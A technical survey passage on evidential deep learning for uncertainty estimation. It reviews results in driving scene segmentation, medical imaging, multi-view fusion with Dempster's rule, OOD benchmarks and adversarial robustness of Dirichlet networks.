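Panoptic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road or car, and separates individual objects, such as two adjacent cars. In *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2022), Sirohi, Marvi and colleagues built EvPSNet, an evidential network for this task. They trained it on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and tested it without retraining on scenes from India, which have less structured roads and some vehicles that do not appear in Cityscapes, such as auto-rickshaws.

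They measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Their panoptic version calculates the error separately for each predicted object or region, so a pedestrian counts as much as the road. For EvPSNet, the confidence is 1 − u. The main baseline was EfficientPS, the network EvPSNet is based on, with and without temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out images.

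| Network | ECE, Cityscapes | Panoptic error, Cityscapes | ECE, India | Panoptic error, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientPS | 12.3% | 25.9% | 19.7% | 40.0% |
| EfficientPS with temperature scaling | 4.5% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 35.7% |
| EvPSNet | 5.3% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 33.0% |

Temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than EvPSNet on Cityscapes, the dataset Sirohi and colleagues used to choose the temperature, but EvPSNet had the lower ECE on data from India. EvPSNet also segmented Cityscapes images slightly better than EfficientPS, with a panoptic quality score of 63.7% against 63.0%. Sirohi and colleagues did not compare EvPSNet with an ensemble.

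The evidential output probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because EvPSNet also has an extra loss and a new way of combining objects with regions. When Sirohi and colleagues added only an evidential output to a different network, its panoptic error was 24.1%, almost the same as the 24.7% with temperature scaling. They attribute the small difference to the lack of an uncertainty estimate for individual objects.

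They also had to tune the evidential loss, because its penalty on misleading evidence made the network underconfident at full strength. They tried several weights and kept 0.06, which gave the best calibration on held-out images. The match between 1 − u and accuracy therefore comes partly from tuning, much as it does with temperature scaling. The squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues preferred gave a panoptic error of 40.4%, compared with 21.2% for the negative log marginal likelihood.

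*Uncertainty-aware LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation* (Sirohi, Marvi and colleagues, 2022) describes a lidar version that takes about 0.09 seconds per scan before its final clean-up step. It uses the uncertainty to choose 20,000 points to re-examine. The re-examination and clean-up together raised panoptic quality from 57.3% to 58.0%, but they also increased the calibration error for class labels from 2.7% to 7.1%.

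Object detection requires only a box around each object. In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) added evidential outputs to the CenterNet detector. They used a Dirichlet distribution for whether an object is present and deep evidential regression for the width and height of its box. They trained it on the German KITTI dataset and also tested it, without retraining, on BDD100K, a different driving dataset. The last three columns give average precision, a measure of detection accuracy.

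| Detector | Frames per second | ECE, KITTI | Cars of medium difficulty, KITTI | Cars, BDD100K | Pedestrians, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 20.6 | 5.8 | 87.3% | 27.6% | 16.5% |
| Dropout, five passes | 4.2 | 5.8 | 87.6% | 29.3% | 13.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 4.1 | 1.7 | 89.5% | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| EvCenterNet | 18.7 | 4.5 | 88.0% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

EvCenterNet was more than four times as fast as the ensemble, but the ensemble was much better calibrated. On BDD100K, EvCenterNet found more objects than the other detectors, but Nallapareddy and colleagues did not report calibration there, so the result is only weak evidence of how good its uncertainty estimates are under new conditions. Its accuracy also depended heavily on other changes. Without dropout in training and two additional kinds of loss, its score for cars on KITTI fell from 88.0% to 78.1%.

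Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, compared five methods on the task of turning camera images into a map of vehicles seen from above. They tested both misclassification detection and the detection of unfamiliar objects. These are the AUROCs for one of their networks on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, with motorcycles as the unfamiliar objects:

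| Method | Wrong pixels | Unfamiliar objects | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 90.9% | 58.4% | not reported |
| Dropout, ten passes | 90.5% | 41.1% | 457 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 93.3% | 38.5% | 147 ms |
| Evidential network | 81.9% | 71.7% | 55 ms |
| Evidential network, also trained on bicycles as unfamiliar objects | 83.8% | 88.9% | not reported |

The evidential network was the worst of the methods at detecting its own errors. It was the best at detecting motorcycles, but not with another network design, where softmax entropy scored 72.8% and the evidential method 66.1%. The area under the precision–recall curve was below 0.1% for every method trained without examples of unfamiliar objects. Motorcycles occupy so few pixels that a car relying on any of these methods would get almost nothing but false alarms.

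Training with bicycles raised that area to 31.5%, though bicycles closely resemble motorcycles. In a test with less similar objects, Yu and colleagues trained on motorcycles, traffic cones and movable objects and tested on barriers. Their own improved loss gave an area of 21.5% for barriers, compared with 33.5% for motorcycles. These tests, like those of EvPSNet and EvCenterNet, used recorded or simulated scenes, and none of the networks controlled a car.

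### Abstaining on chest radiographs

Radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which nine radiologists detected only half of the abnormalities on average, although they rarely reported one that wasn't there. Ghesu and colleagues trained evidential networks to decide whether an image shows a particular abnormality. The system abstains when the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold.

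The training images came from a US cancer screening trial with 185,421 X-rays of about 56,000 patients. Two radiologists re-read 565 test images, and each image's final label was the majority of their two opinions and the original label. The table gives AUROCs for the images left after the system rejected the most uncertain ones.

| Abnormality | Earlier classifier | None rejected | 10% rejected | 25% rejected | 50% rejected |
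|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 82% | 81% | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| Heart abnormality | 93% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Average of five | 85% | 86% | 89% | 91% | 93% |

The network was barely better than the earlier classifier unless it was allowed to abstain. An ensemble of five evidential networks did no better than one trained with dropout, but there was no comparison with an ensemble of ordinary classifiers.

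Rejecting images by any reasonable measure of doubt should raise accuracy on the rest, so the comparison with plain probability matters. Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, conclude that probability alone is not effective for rejecting images. They tested this by rejecting images with probabilities near 0.5, but they took those probabilities from the earlier classifier, not from their own network.

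The two measures may be nearly interchangeable in their own network, as they were in the original evidential network. With two classes and evidence for only one, the other has a probability of u/2, where u is the uncertainty mass. Two of their example images fit this formula, one with an uncertainty mass of 0.90 and a probability of 0.45, and the other with 0.11 and 0.05. If most images do, rejecting by probability would remove almost the same images as rejecting by uncertainty mass.

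Uncertainty was also higher for mislabelled images. In a second dataset, software had extracted the labels from written reports, and four radiologists re-read 689 of the images for fluid around the lungs. The average u was 0.41 where they changed the label and 0.16 where they kept it. Removing the most uncertain 15% of the training images and retraining raised the AUROC from 89% to 93%.

The 2020 paper adds two other tasks. For telling left from right kidneys in ultrasound images, rejecting 20% of the images raised the AUROC from 97.2% to 99.1%. For finding small brain tumours in MRI slices from 16 patients, rejecting half the slices raised the AUROC from 88% to 92.5%. Rejecting 80% raised it to 96%, but would save a radiologist little work.

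In both chest studies, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results do not show whether u would rise on images from another hospital's scanner or patients. Ghesu and colleagues also did not test the system prospectively, on new patients during their care, and they noted that it was not commercially available. Other methods can also estimate uncertainty in chest imaging. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) cites a Bayesian network that does so when distinguishing COVID-19, pneumonia and normal lungs.

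### Outlining brain tumours

Doctors outline tumours on scans to plan treatment and measure its effect. *TBraTS* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) applies an evidential output to each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The network assigns each voxel to the background or one of three types of tumour tissue, and the voxels' uncertainty masses form a map that a doctor can view beside the outline. The team used MRI scans of 335 patients from a public competition, with 265 for training, 35 for validation and 35 for testing, and repeated the experiment with five different splits.

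To test robustness, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the scans. Two standard segmentation networks quickly lost accuracy, while the same networks with evidential outputs lost less. Calibration worsened for every method as the noise increased, but more slowly for the evidential networks than for dropout or an ensemble. Adding noise is a limited test of how the networks handle new conditions, because another hospital's scans may also differ in contrast, resolution or the patients' diseases.

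The evidential network took 0.9 seconds per scan, compared with 106 seconds for dropout and 195 seconds for the ensemble. Running one network once can't explain the 217-fold difference from the ensemble, which should take only about as many times longer as it has networks. The methods also used different underlying networks, and changing the network alone raised the evidential method's time to 5 seconds. Zou and colleagues therefore show that the method can be fast, but not how much of the speed comes from the evidential output.

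*Trustworthy Multi-phase Liver Tumor Segmentation via Evidence-based Uncertainty* (2023) applies the same formulas to liver scans taken in several phases, forming a separate opinion about every pixel in each phase.

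## Combining several views of the same case with Dempster's rule (2021 to now)

Some systems form a separate opinion from each source of data about a case, such as each phase of a liver scan or the photograph and the text on a recipe page, and must combine these opinions into a single answer. Researchers call each source a view. Trusted multi-view classification (TMC), which Han, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and extended in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), trains one evidential network for each view and fuses their opinions with Dempster's rule. TMC does not assign fixed weights to the views, because a view may be informative for one case and useless for the next. A view with a high uncertainty mass for a given case has little influence on the answer.

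### The reduced rule and its guarantees

Evidential networks put mass only on single classes and on the whole set, so Han and colleagues could use a much shorter version of Dempster's rule. For two views with belief masses b_k¹ and b_k² and uncertainty masses u¹ and u², it is

b_k = (b_k¹·b_k² + b_k¹·u² + b_k²·u¹) / (1 − C), u = u¹·u² / (1 − C)

where the conflict C is the sum of b_i¹·b_j² over all pairs of different classes. Further views join one at a time, in any order.

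Lu, Buntine and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Conflicting Views*, give an equivalent formula in terms of evidence:

e_k = e_k¹ + e_k² + e_k¹·e_k² / K

Without the last term, this would be cumulative fusion. The last term is a bonus for agreement, and nothing is subtracted for disagreement.

The loss for each opinion is the expected cross-entropy plus Sensoy and colleagues' penalty on misleading evidence. Han and colleagues sum this loss over the opinions from every view and the fused opinion, so each network learns to classify on its own and to contribute to the joint answer.

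They prove four statements about adding a view to an existing opinion:

- Belief in the true class does not fall if the new view gives that class at least as much belief as the existing opinion gives any class.
- A very uncertain view can do little harm. If the existing opinion has a belief of 0.7 in the true class and u = 0.2, a view with u = 0.9 can lower that belief by at most 0.08.
- The fused uncertainty mass is never higher than that of either input.
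- The fused uncertainty mass rises with the uncertainty mass of each input.

Nobody can check the condition in the first statement for a new case, because the true class is unknown. Later critics mainly targeted the third statement.

### Accuracy and noisy views

Han and colleagues compared TMC with four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single view, giving each method its best view. They also tested a version of TMC with an extra "pseudo-view", made by joining the features of all the other views.

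| Dataset | Views | Best single-view method | TMC | TMC with pseudo-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Six numerical descriptions of one image | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| CUB (birds) | Photograph and text | 90.2% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| PIE (faces) | Three descriptions of one photograph | 84.4% | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | Features from two image networks | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
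| Scene15 (places) | Three descriptions of one photograph | 53.0% | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| HMDB (human actions) | Two descriptions of one video | 59.9% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

TMC had more information than its rivals here, so the table is weak evidence about the fusion rule. A test on 86,796 web pages about food is more informative. An ordinary evidential network reached 87.4% with its better view and 90.5% when it received image and text features together, while TMC reached 91.3%. Using both views therefore accounted for 3.1 of the 3.9 percentage points that TMC gained over the single-view network.

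Han and colleagues also added random noise to one view of the test cases, or to three of the six views for the digits. All the methods received every view in this test, and TMC lost far less accuracy than the others, which lost much of theirs. TMC copes well with noise because noise tends to raise the uncertainty mass of the damaged view, which would not happen if a clear photograph were attached to the wrong text.

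### When the views disagree

Suppose that view 1 has belief masses (0.7, 0, 0.1) over three classes and uncertainty u = 0.2, while view 2 has (0, 0.6, 0.1) and u = 0.3. The conflict C is 0.42 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.55. Dividing the remaining products by 1 − C = 0.45 gives belief masses of (0.467, 0.267, 0.133) and u = 0.133. The combined uncertainty is lower than that of either view, even though the views disagree sharply.

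Han and colleagues also write that conflict increases u, which seems to contradict their own third statement. Both are true in a sense. If view 2 had supported class 1 instead, with belief masses of (0.6, 0, 0.1), the fused u would have been only 0.069. Conflict makes u higher than agreement would, but never higher than it was before fusion. Other rules give different results for the same two cases:

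| Fusion rule | u if the views agree | u if they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.069 | 0.133 |
| Cumulative | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Averaging | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Averaging after conflict-based discounting | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Jøsang's scheme counts conflict as dissonance rather than as part of the uncertainty u, so a low u is not necessarily a mistake here. However, a system that uses u alone to decide whether its answer is reliable can miss the conflict.

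In *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, Xu, Si and colleagues (2024) argued that an unreliable or conflicting view should increase uncertainty. They replaced Dempster's rule with averaging fusion and added a consistency loss that penalises conflict between views during training. The loss uses the degree of conflict between each pair of views, defined as in Jøsang's method for revising trust. In the example above, the degree of conflict is 0.37.

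They trained on normal data and then altered some of the test cases by adding noise or replacing one view with one from another class. The table gives accuracy on the normal and altered test sets.

| Dataset | TMC | Method with cumulative fusion | Averaging and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 91.9%, 61.7% | 92.3%, 68.2% | 94.7%, 84.0% |
| Scene15 | 67.7%, 42.3% | 75.6%, 48.4% | 76.2%, 57.0% |
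| HMDB | 65.2%, 47.2% | 88.2%, 67.6% | 90.8%, 70.8% |
| Caltech101 | 92.8%, 90.2% | 94.6%, 90.6% | 95.4%, 92.4% |

HMDB and Caltech101 have two views each, and averaging two sets of evidence always ranks the same class first as adding them does. Averaging therefore can't directly explain the advantage over cumulative fusion on these datasets, which must come from training, although Xu and colleagues credit averaging for the results on conflicting data. The advantage over TMC on normal data is also uncertain. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which Cai Xu also co-wrote, reran both methods on Scene15 and reported 66.4% for TMC and 66.1% for the averaging method.

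Averaging also doesn't raise the uncertainty when views conflict. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, point out that the fused u is the harmonic mean of the views' uncertainty masses, whichever classes the views support. Two confident views that contradict each other therefore produce a confident result. Averaging in pairs also halves the weight of all the earlier views each time a new one is added. With six views, the last has a weight of 1/2 and the first only 1/32.

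Bezirganyan and colleagues instead discount each view before averaging all of them at once. They multiply a view's belief masses by one minus its degree of conflict with each of the other views, and move the rest to uncertainty. A setting called λ controls how strict the discounting is. In the example, at λ = 1, both views keep 63% of their belief and u rises to 0.53. At λ = 3, u is only 0.25, so the choice of λ could decide whether a system abstains.

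To test this, they replaced one view in each test case with a view from another class and measured how well u separated the altered cases from the originals. These are the AUROCs at λ = 1:

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Averaging in pairs | Discounting, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 72% | 54% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 61% | 51% | 80% |
| PIE | 36% | 35% | 71% |
| CUB | 53% | 50% | 57% |
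| Scene15 | 54% | 53% | 53% |

On PIE, the older rules usually gave the altered cases less uncertainty than the originals. Discounting did not help on Scene15, where every view was already so uncertain that the degree of conflict stayed low. Discounting left accuracy almost unchanged on all five datasets.

### Learning which view to trust

Discounting both sides of a disagreement treats them as equally suspect. Lu and colleagues use the *Titanic* to illustrate the problem. The captain and a polar bear see only the tip of an iceberg and judge the route safe. Their opinions, written as (safe, unsafe, uncertain), are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). A dolphin sees the ice below the surface, and its opinion is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Combining all three with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.68 in "safe" and leaves almost no uncertainty.

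Lu and colleagues' method trains an additional network for each view to estimate whether that view's prediction is correct for the given case. It discounts each view's opinion by this estimate, using Jøsang's later rule, and then fuses the discounted opinions with Dempster's rule. If the estimates were 0.9 for the dolphin and 0.3 for the other two, the belief in "unsafe" would be 0.73 and u would be 0.12. Lu and colleagues prefer this to a consistency loss, which can pull a correct minority view towards an incorrect majority.

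Learned trust only helps if the trust network detects when a view fails. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the method was more accurate than TMC on all six datasets, scoring 98.3% against TMC's 87.6% on photographs of leaves. But in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found the same method less accurate than TMC on five of seven datasets, and on one set of land-use images it scored 20% against TMC's 61%.

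Some conflicts arise because each network has to choose a single class. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a room that looks like a bathroom based on the photograph and text, while the depth image suggests a bedroom. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) points out that a view may support a group of classes without distinguishing between them. If the depth network could assign its belief to "bathroom or bedroom", its opinion would not conflict with the photograph. The general form of Dempster's rule can combine such opinions, but the reduced form excludes them.

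### Evidence on different scales

Fusion by uncertainty mass also requires that the same amount of evidence mean the same thing in every view. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not, because the networks are trained separately and nothing in that training puts their evidence on a common scale. Changing only the depth of one network changed its uncertainty for the same input.

The scale of each view's evidence can change which class the fusion favours. In the three-class example, view 1 has evidence of (10.5, 0, 1.5) and view 2 has (0, 6, 1), and their fusion favours class 1. If view 2's network produced three times as much evidence in the same proportions, fusion would favour class 2. *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* describes a similar bias between classes, in which those with many training examples receive too much evidence.

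Zhang and colleagues use a router, a network that takes the features of all the views as input and assigns each view a weight. The fused evidence is the weighted sum of the evidence from each view and from one more network, whose input is all the views together. The expected calibration error averaged 18.2% over eight datasets, compared with 26.5% for the best earlier method.

The router accounts for only part of the improvement in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same networks but weighted them by uncertainty, the best variant was just 0.9 percentage points less accurate. The router's weights correlated at 0.78 with each network's overall accuracy but at only 0.18 with whether its individual predictions were correct. The router had mostly learned which views are good in general, although these methods are meant to judge each case separately.

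The new method also remained sensitive to the scale of the features. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shrank the features of each view at test time, its accuracy on the land-use images fell from 80% to about 65%. It was still the most accurate method, but TMC's accuracy fell less, from 61% to between 53% and 57%.

### Are views of one object independent?

Dempster's rule assumes independent sources. One can rewrite the evidence formula as

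1 + e_k/K = (1 + e_k¹/K) × (1 + e_k²/K)

so each view multiplies the support for a class, and an exact copy of a view squares it. Fusing view 1 in the example with a copy of itself would lower u from 0.2 to 0.047, although the copy adds no information.

Two views of the same object can be independent in the sense Dempster's rule requires if, once the true class is known, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Most of the benchmarks probably fail this test. The six views of a handwritten digit all come from one image, so a smudge can affect all of them. A photograph and a written description are more separate, but their networks still learn from the same labels. A consistency loss increases the dependence by training the views to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The pseudo-view in the extended TMC repeats information from every other view. It often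 improves accuracy, but Dempster's rule treats it as a new source and lowers u.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by adding up to four copied views to four datasets. The averaging method's mean accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. A single copy does not affect this rule, but averaging in pairs could explain the fall. If the four copies came last, they would have 15/16 of the total weight.

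They also built a small dataset in which view A identifies class 1 and view C identifies class 2. They added one or two copies of a view B that closely resembles A, and averaged the outputs. With two copies, confidence on class 1 rose by 5.6 points while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On class 2, confidence fell by 11.2 points and accuracy by 4.3. Repeated evidence can therefore make a system overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

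Underconfidence was the larger problem on ordinary data. In the same paper, the averaging method classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly but had a calibration error of 60%, which implies an average confidence of about 37%. TMC's calibration error was 16% on the digits but 82% on the leaves, which have 100 classes. The prior weight equals the number of classes, which probably contributes to the higher error on the leaves.

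Wang and colleagues' method, CAFE, discounts views whose evidence is similar. For each pair of views, it sums the differences in evidence across the classes and divides by the total for all pairs. The result is the share of belief that one view passes to the other. With four copied views, CAFE's average accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Its average calibration error on ordinary data was 7.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method.

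However, two independent views that are both right will also produce similar evidence in a single case, and CAFE discounts them as if they were dependent. Its formula also makes the shares for all pairs sum to one, so with two views, the only pair has a share of one and gets no discount, however closely the views are related. With six views, the 15 pairs have an average share of 1/15, even if all the views are independent. Detecting dependence would require comparing the views' errors over many labelled cases.

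## Test results on unfamiliar inputs, errors and abstention (2021 to now)

Most of the scores so far come from the people who invented the methods and also chose the datasets, networks and rival methods. Other researchers have since retrained many methods on a shared network. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods, and *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23. Both used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

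Results depend heavily on the task. In far-OOD detection, the unfamiliar inputs differ in kind from the training data, as when a network trained on digits is given letters. In near-OOD detection, they belong to new classes that resemble the training classes. Misclassification detection and abstention both rank predictions by uncertainty, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Detecting errors and avoiding them

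Suppose two networks each classify ten images. Network A gets six right and gives its four errors the highest uncertainty. Network B gets nine right, and its single error has the third-highest uncertainty. A detects its errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. B's AUROC is only 78%, because two of its nine correct predictions are more uncertain than the error. If each network abstains on its most uncertain images, the accuracy on the rest is:

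| Images answered | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 9 | 67% | 89% |
| 8 | 75% | 88% |
| 7 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

B is at least as accurate at every level of abstention, because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

Benchmarks summarise such a table by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the average accuracy over all possible shares of cases answered. For a network with accuracy a on all cases, the area is at most a(1 − ln a). This limit is 97.5% for an accuracy of 78.5% and 95.0% for an accuracy of 70%, so good ranking can't fully make up for low accuracy.

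Mucsányi and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it with each method for 50 more passes through the data. Evidential and posterior networks detected misclassifications considerably better than the rest. Most other methods, including dropout and ensembles, had AUROCs within 1.4 percentage points of plain softmax. The evidential and posterior networks lost their lead on abstention because they were less accurate. Their lead in misclassification detection also disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from every method.

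The tuning may have contributed to this trade-off, because Mucsányi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its AUROC for misclassification detection, which doesn't penalise low accuracy. The penalty on misleading evidence may also contribute, because it can make the network's errors easier to spot. But Yu and colleagues' evidential network was the worst method at detecting its own errors, so the advantage isn't universal.

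The evidential network was still fast. It took 0.08 seconds to process a batch of ImageNet images, compared with 0.06 for plain softmax, 0.48 for an ensemble and 2.1 for dropout.

### Near and far OOD inputs

Hofman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 20 more passes on ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. For the evidential and posterior networks, they used the uncertainty mass u to detect OOD images. For abstention, they used entropy for the evidential networks and the highest class probability for the posterior networks. The table gives the area under the accuracy–coverage curve for abstention and the AUROC for OOD detection. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) measures how close an image's features lie to those of the training images.

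| Method | ImageNet: abstention | Near OOD | Far OOD | CIFAR-10: abstention | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% | 99.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Dropout | 92.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% | 99.0% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 99.7% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 99.5% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Evidential network | 90.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
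| Posterior network | 87.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% | 98.9% | 83.7% | 88.7% |

The evidential and posterior networks did worse than plain softmax in every column. The ensemble beat softmax throughout, but training it on ImageNet took about 25 hours instead of 3. DDU needs only one network and beat softmax everywhere except on near-OOD images for ImageNet, where it was much worse.

A natural posterior network had AUROCs of 25.6% and 22.0% on CIFAR-10, so it usually assigned more evidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Charpentier and colleagues had reported good detection with this method. Scores so far below random guessing may reflect a problem in the retraining rather than the method.

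The gap between near and far OOD is clear on CIFAR-10, where the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the label "near" is a poor guide to difficulty, because scores vary widely between the datasets behind the averages. The ensemble scored 71.7% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set containing the new classes that are easiest to confuse with familiar ones. It scored 84.9% on NINCO, the other near-OOD set, which is higher than its 81.5% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plants and animals.

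These results are strong evidence against using the original evidential network as a general replacement for softmax, but the ImageNet comparison may disadvantage Dirichlet networks. The starting network had learned its features with an ordinary loss, and the posterior network had to distinguish 1,000 classes using only 16 features. Neither benchmark included prior networks, which train on OOD examples. Eyke Hüllermeier, a co-author of *probly*, had also co-written a theoretical critique of learning epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss.

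### Are the two kinds of uncertainty separate?

Dirichlet networks are meant to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this for the 12 methods in their benchmark that describe a distribution over probability vectors. They used expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two measures was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10.

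Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet's training set. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this rarity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that an estimate from plain softmax and one from a distance-based detector had a correlation of only 0.15.

For the evidential network on CIFAR-10, the correlation between expected entropy and mutual information was 0.9993. This is probably because the network usually assigns nearly all its evidence to one class, so the amount of that evidence determines both estimates. With ten classes, raising the evidence for one class from 10 to 90 lowers the expected entropy from 1.49 to 0.46 and the mutual information from 0.19 to 0.04.

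When Mucsányi and colleagues trained the evidential network on all of CIFAR-10 instead of a tenth of it, its average mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, fell from 0.30 to 0.08, as expected. But its expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, also fell, from 1.70 to 0.72, although more data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* reports the opposite trend for evidential learning on artificial data, where the true class probabilities are known everywhere. Each example is a point in a plane, and the two classes tend to lie at different distances from the centre. As the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points, the evidential network's average uncertainty on test points rose, while that of the five other methods fell or stayed constant. The study measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability instead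 of mutual information, which may explain part of the disagreement with the CIFAR-10 result.

The same study also tested points far from the training data. Most training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, while the test points were 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away. None of the ReLU networks became more uncertain there, whether they used evidential learning, dropout or an ensemble. This fits the theorem by Hein and colleagues on inputs far from the data. Two methods that don't use neural networks, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, did become more uncertain. The paper warns against generalising beyond its three simple datasets, but the failure on two-dimensional data means that evidential networks can't be relied on in general to become more uncertain far from their training data.

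### Adversarial attacks

Small deliberate changes to an image can make the uncertainty estimates of Dirichlet networks unreliable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested an evidential network, a posterior network, a prior network and a Dirichlet network trained to imitate an ensemble. The main attack changes the image in small steps that increase the classification loss, and keeps the total change within a chosen radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009, which a person would barely notice.

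The table gives areas under the precision–recall curve for separating correct from wrong predictions, attacked from original photographs, and CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. In the last column, the attack alters the house numbers to make the network less uncertain about them.

| Network | Correct or wrong, no attack | Correct or wrong, radius 0.5 | Attacked or original, radius 0.5 | Photograph or house number, no attack | Photograph or house number, radius 0.5 |
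|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 97.9% | 10.2% | 46.3% | 80.3% | 34.6% |
| Posterior | 98.7% | 7.8% | 42.1% | 81.8% | 23.3% |
| Prior | 92.9% | 37.6% | 55.6% | 54.4% | 19.5% |
| Imitating an ensemble | 97.6% | 18.1% | 57.3% | 82.8% | 20.8% |

Kopetzki and colleagues' scores for telling correct predictions from wrong ones make sense only if the task is to find the correct ones. They describe it as finding the wrong ones, but then the scores should approach 100% as the attack made every prediction wrong. If the task is to find correct predictions, a random ranking would score the same as the network's accuracy, which is high before an attack and very low after one. The fall from 97.9% to 10.2% therefore reflects lost accuracy as well as worse ranking.

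Most of the networks detected attacks little better or worse than random ranking, which scores 50% with equal numbers of attacked and original images. At a radius of 4, the posterior network scored 31.2%, almost the lowest possible score, so nearly every attacked photograph received less uncertainty than the originals. The attack did not target uncertainty, but raising the loss can reduce it, because the loss is highest when the network confidently supports a wrong class.

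Attacks on the uncertainty estimates also worked. If the test used all 10,000 photographs and 26,032 house numbers, random ranking would score about 28% in the last column, which is higher than three of the four networks scored.

The posterior network's density model helped with one kind of data, tabular motor measurements, which have no fixed upper limit. It scored 99.0% at detecting attacks of radius 4, compared with 41.7% for the evidential network, but it still missed smaller attacks.

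Training on attacked images made the predicted classes more robust but did not help the networks detect attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues also calculated guarantees that a network's decision about whether an image is familiar would stay the same under any change to the image within some radius. With ordinary training and the lowest noise setting, the posterior network made correct, guaranteed decisions for 99.3% of house numbers but only 23.6% of photographs. Its decisions for another 74.9% of photographs were guaranteed but wrong. The prior network made correct, guaranteed decisions for 83.2% of photographs but only 3.7% of house numbers.

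Three of the study's authors had invented posterior networks. The main tests did not include softmax or an ensemble, so the study shows that Dirichlet networks are vulnerable, but not whether they are more vulnerable than other methods.

### What distorts comparisons

Tuning on OOD examples can make a detector look better than it is. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the OOD images were ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults at the second of five severity levels. The best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class. It was also the only method trained on examples of these faults at that level. Ensembles overtook it at the third level, and plain softmax did at the fourth. The Mahalanobis method was also almost useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

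OOD also had a different meaning in this test than in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, because blurring an image of a dog doesn't change its class. A method can respond strongly to poor image quality without detecting new classes.

Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on 13 measures, and for nine of those measures the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less, including 0.37 for OOD detection. Misclassification detection got worse along with accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet most methods remained almost as good at it even when severe corruption cut accuracy below 25%.

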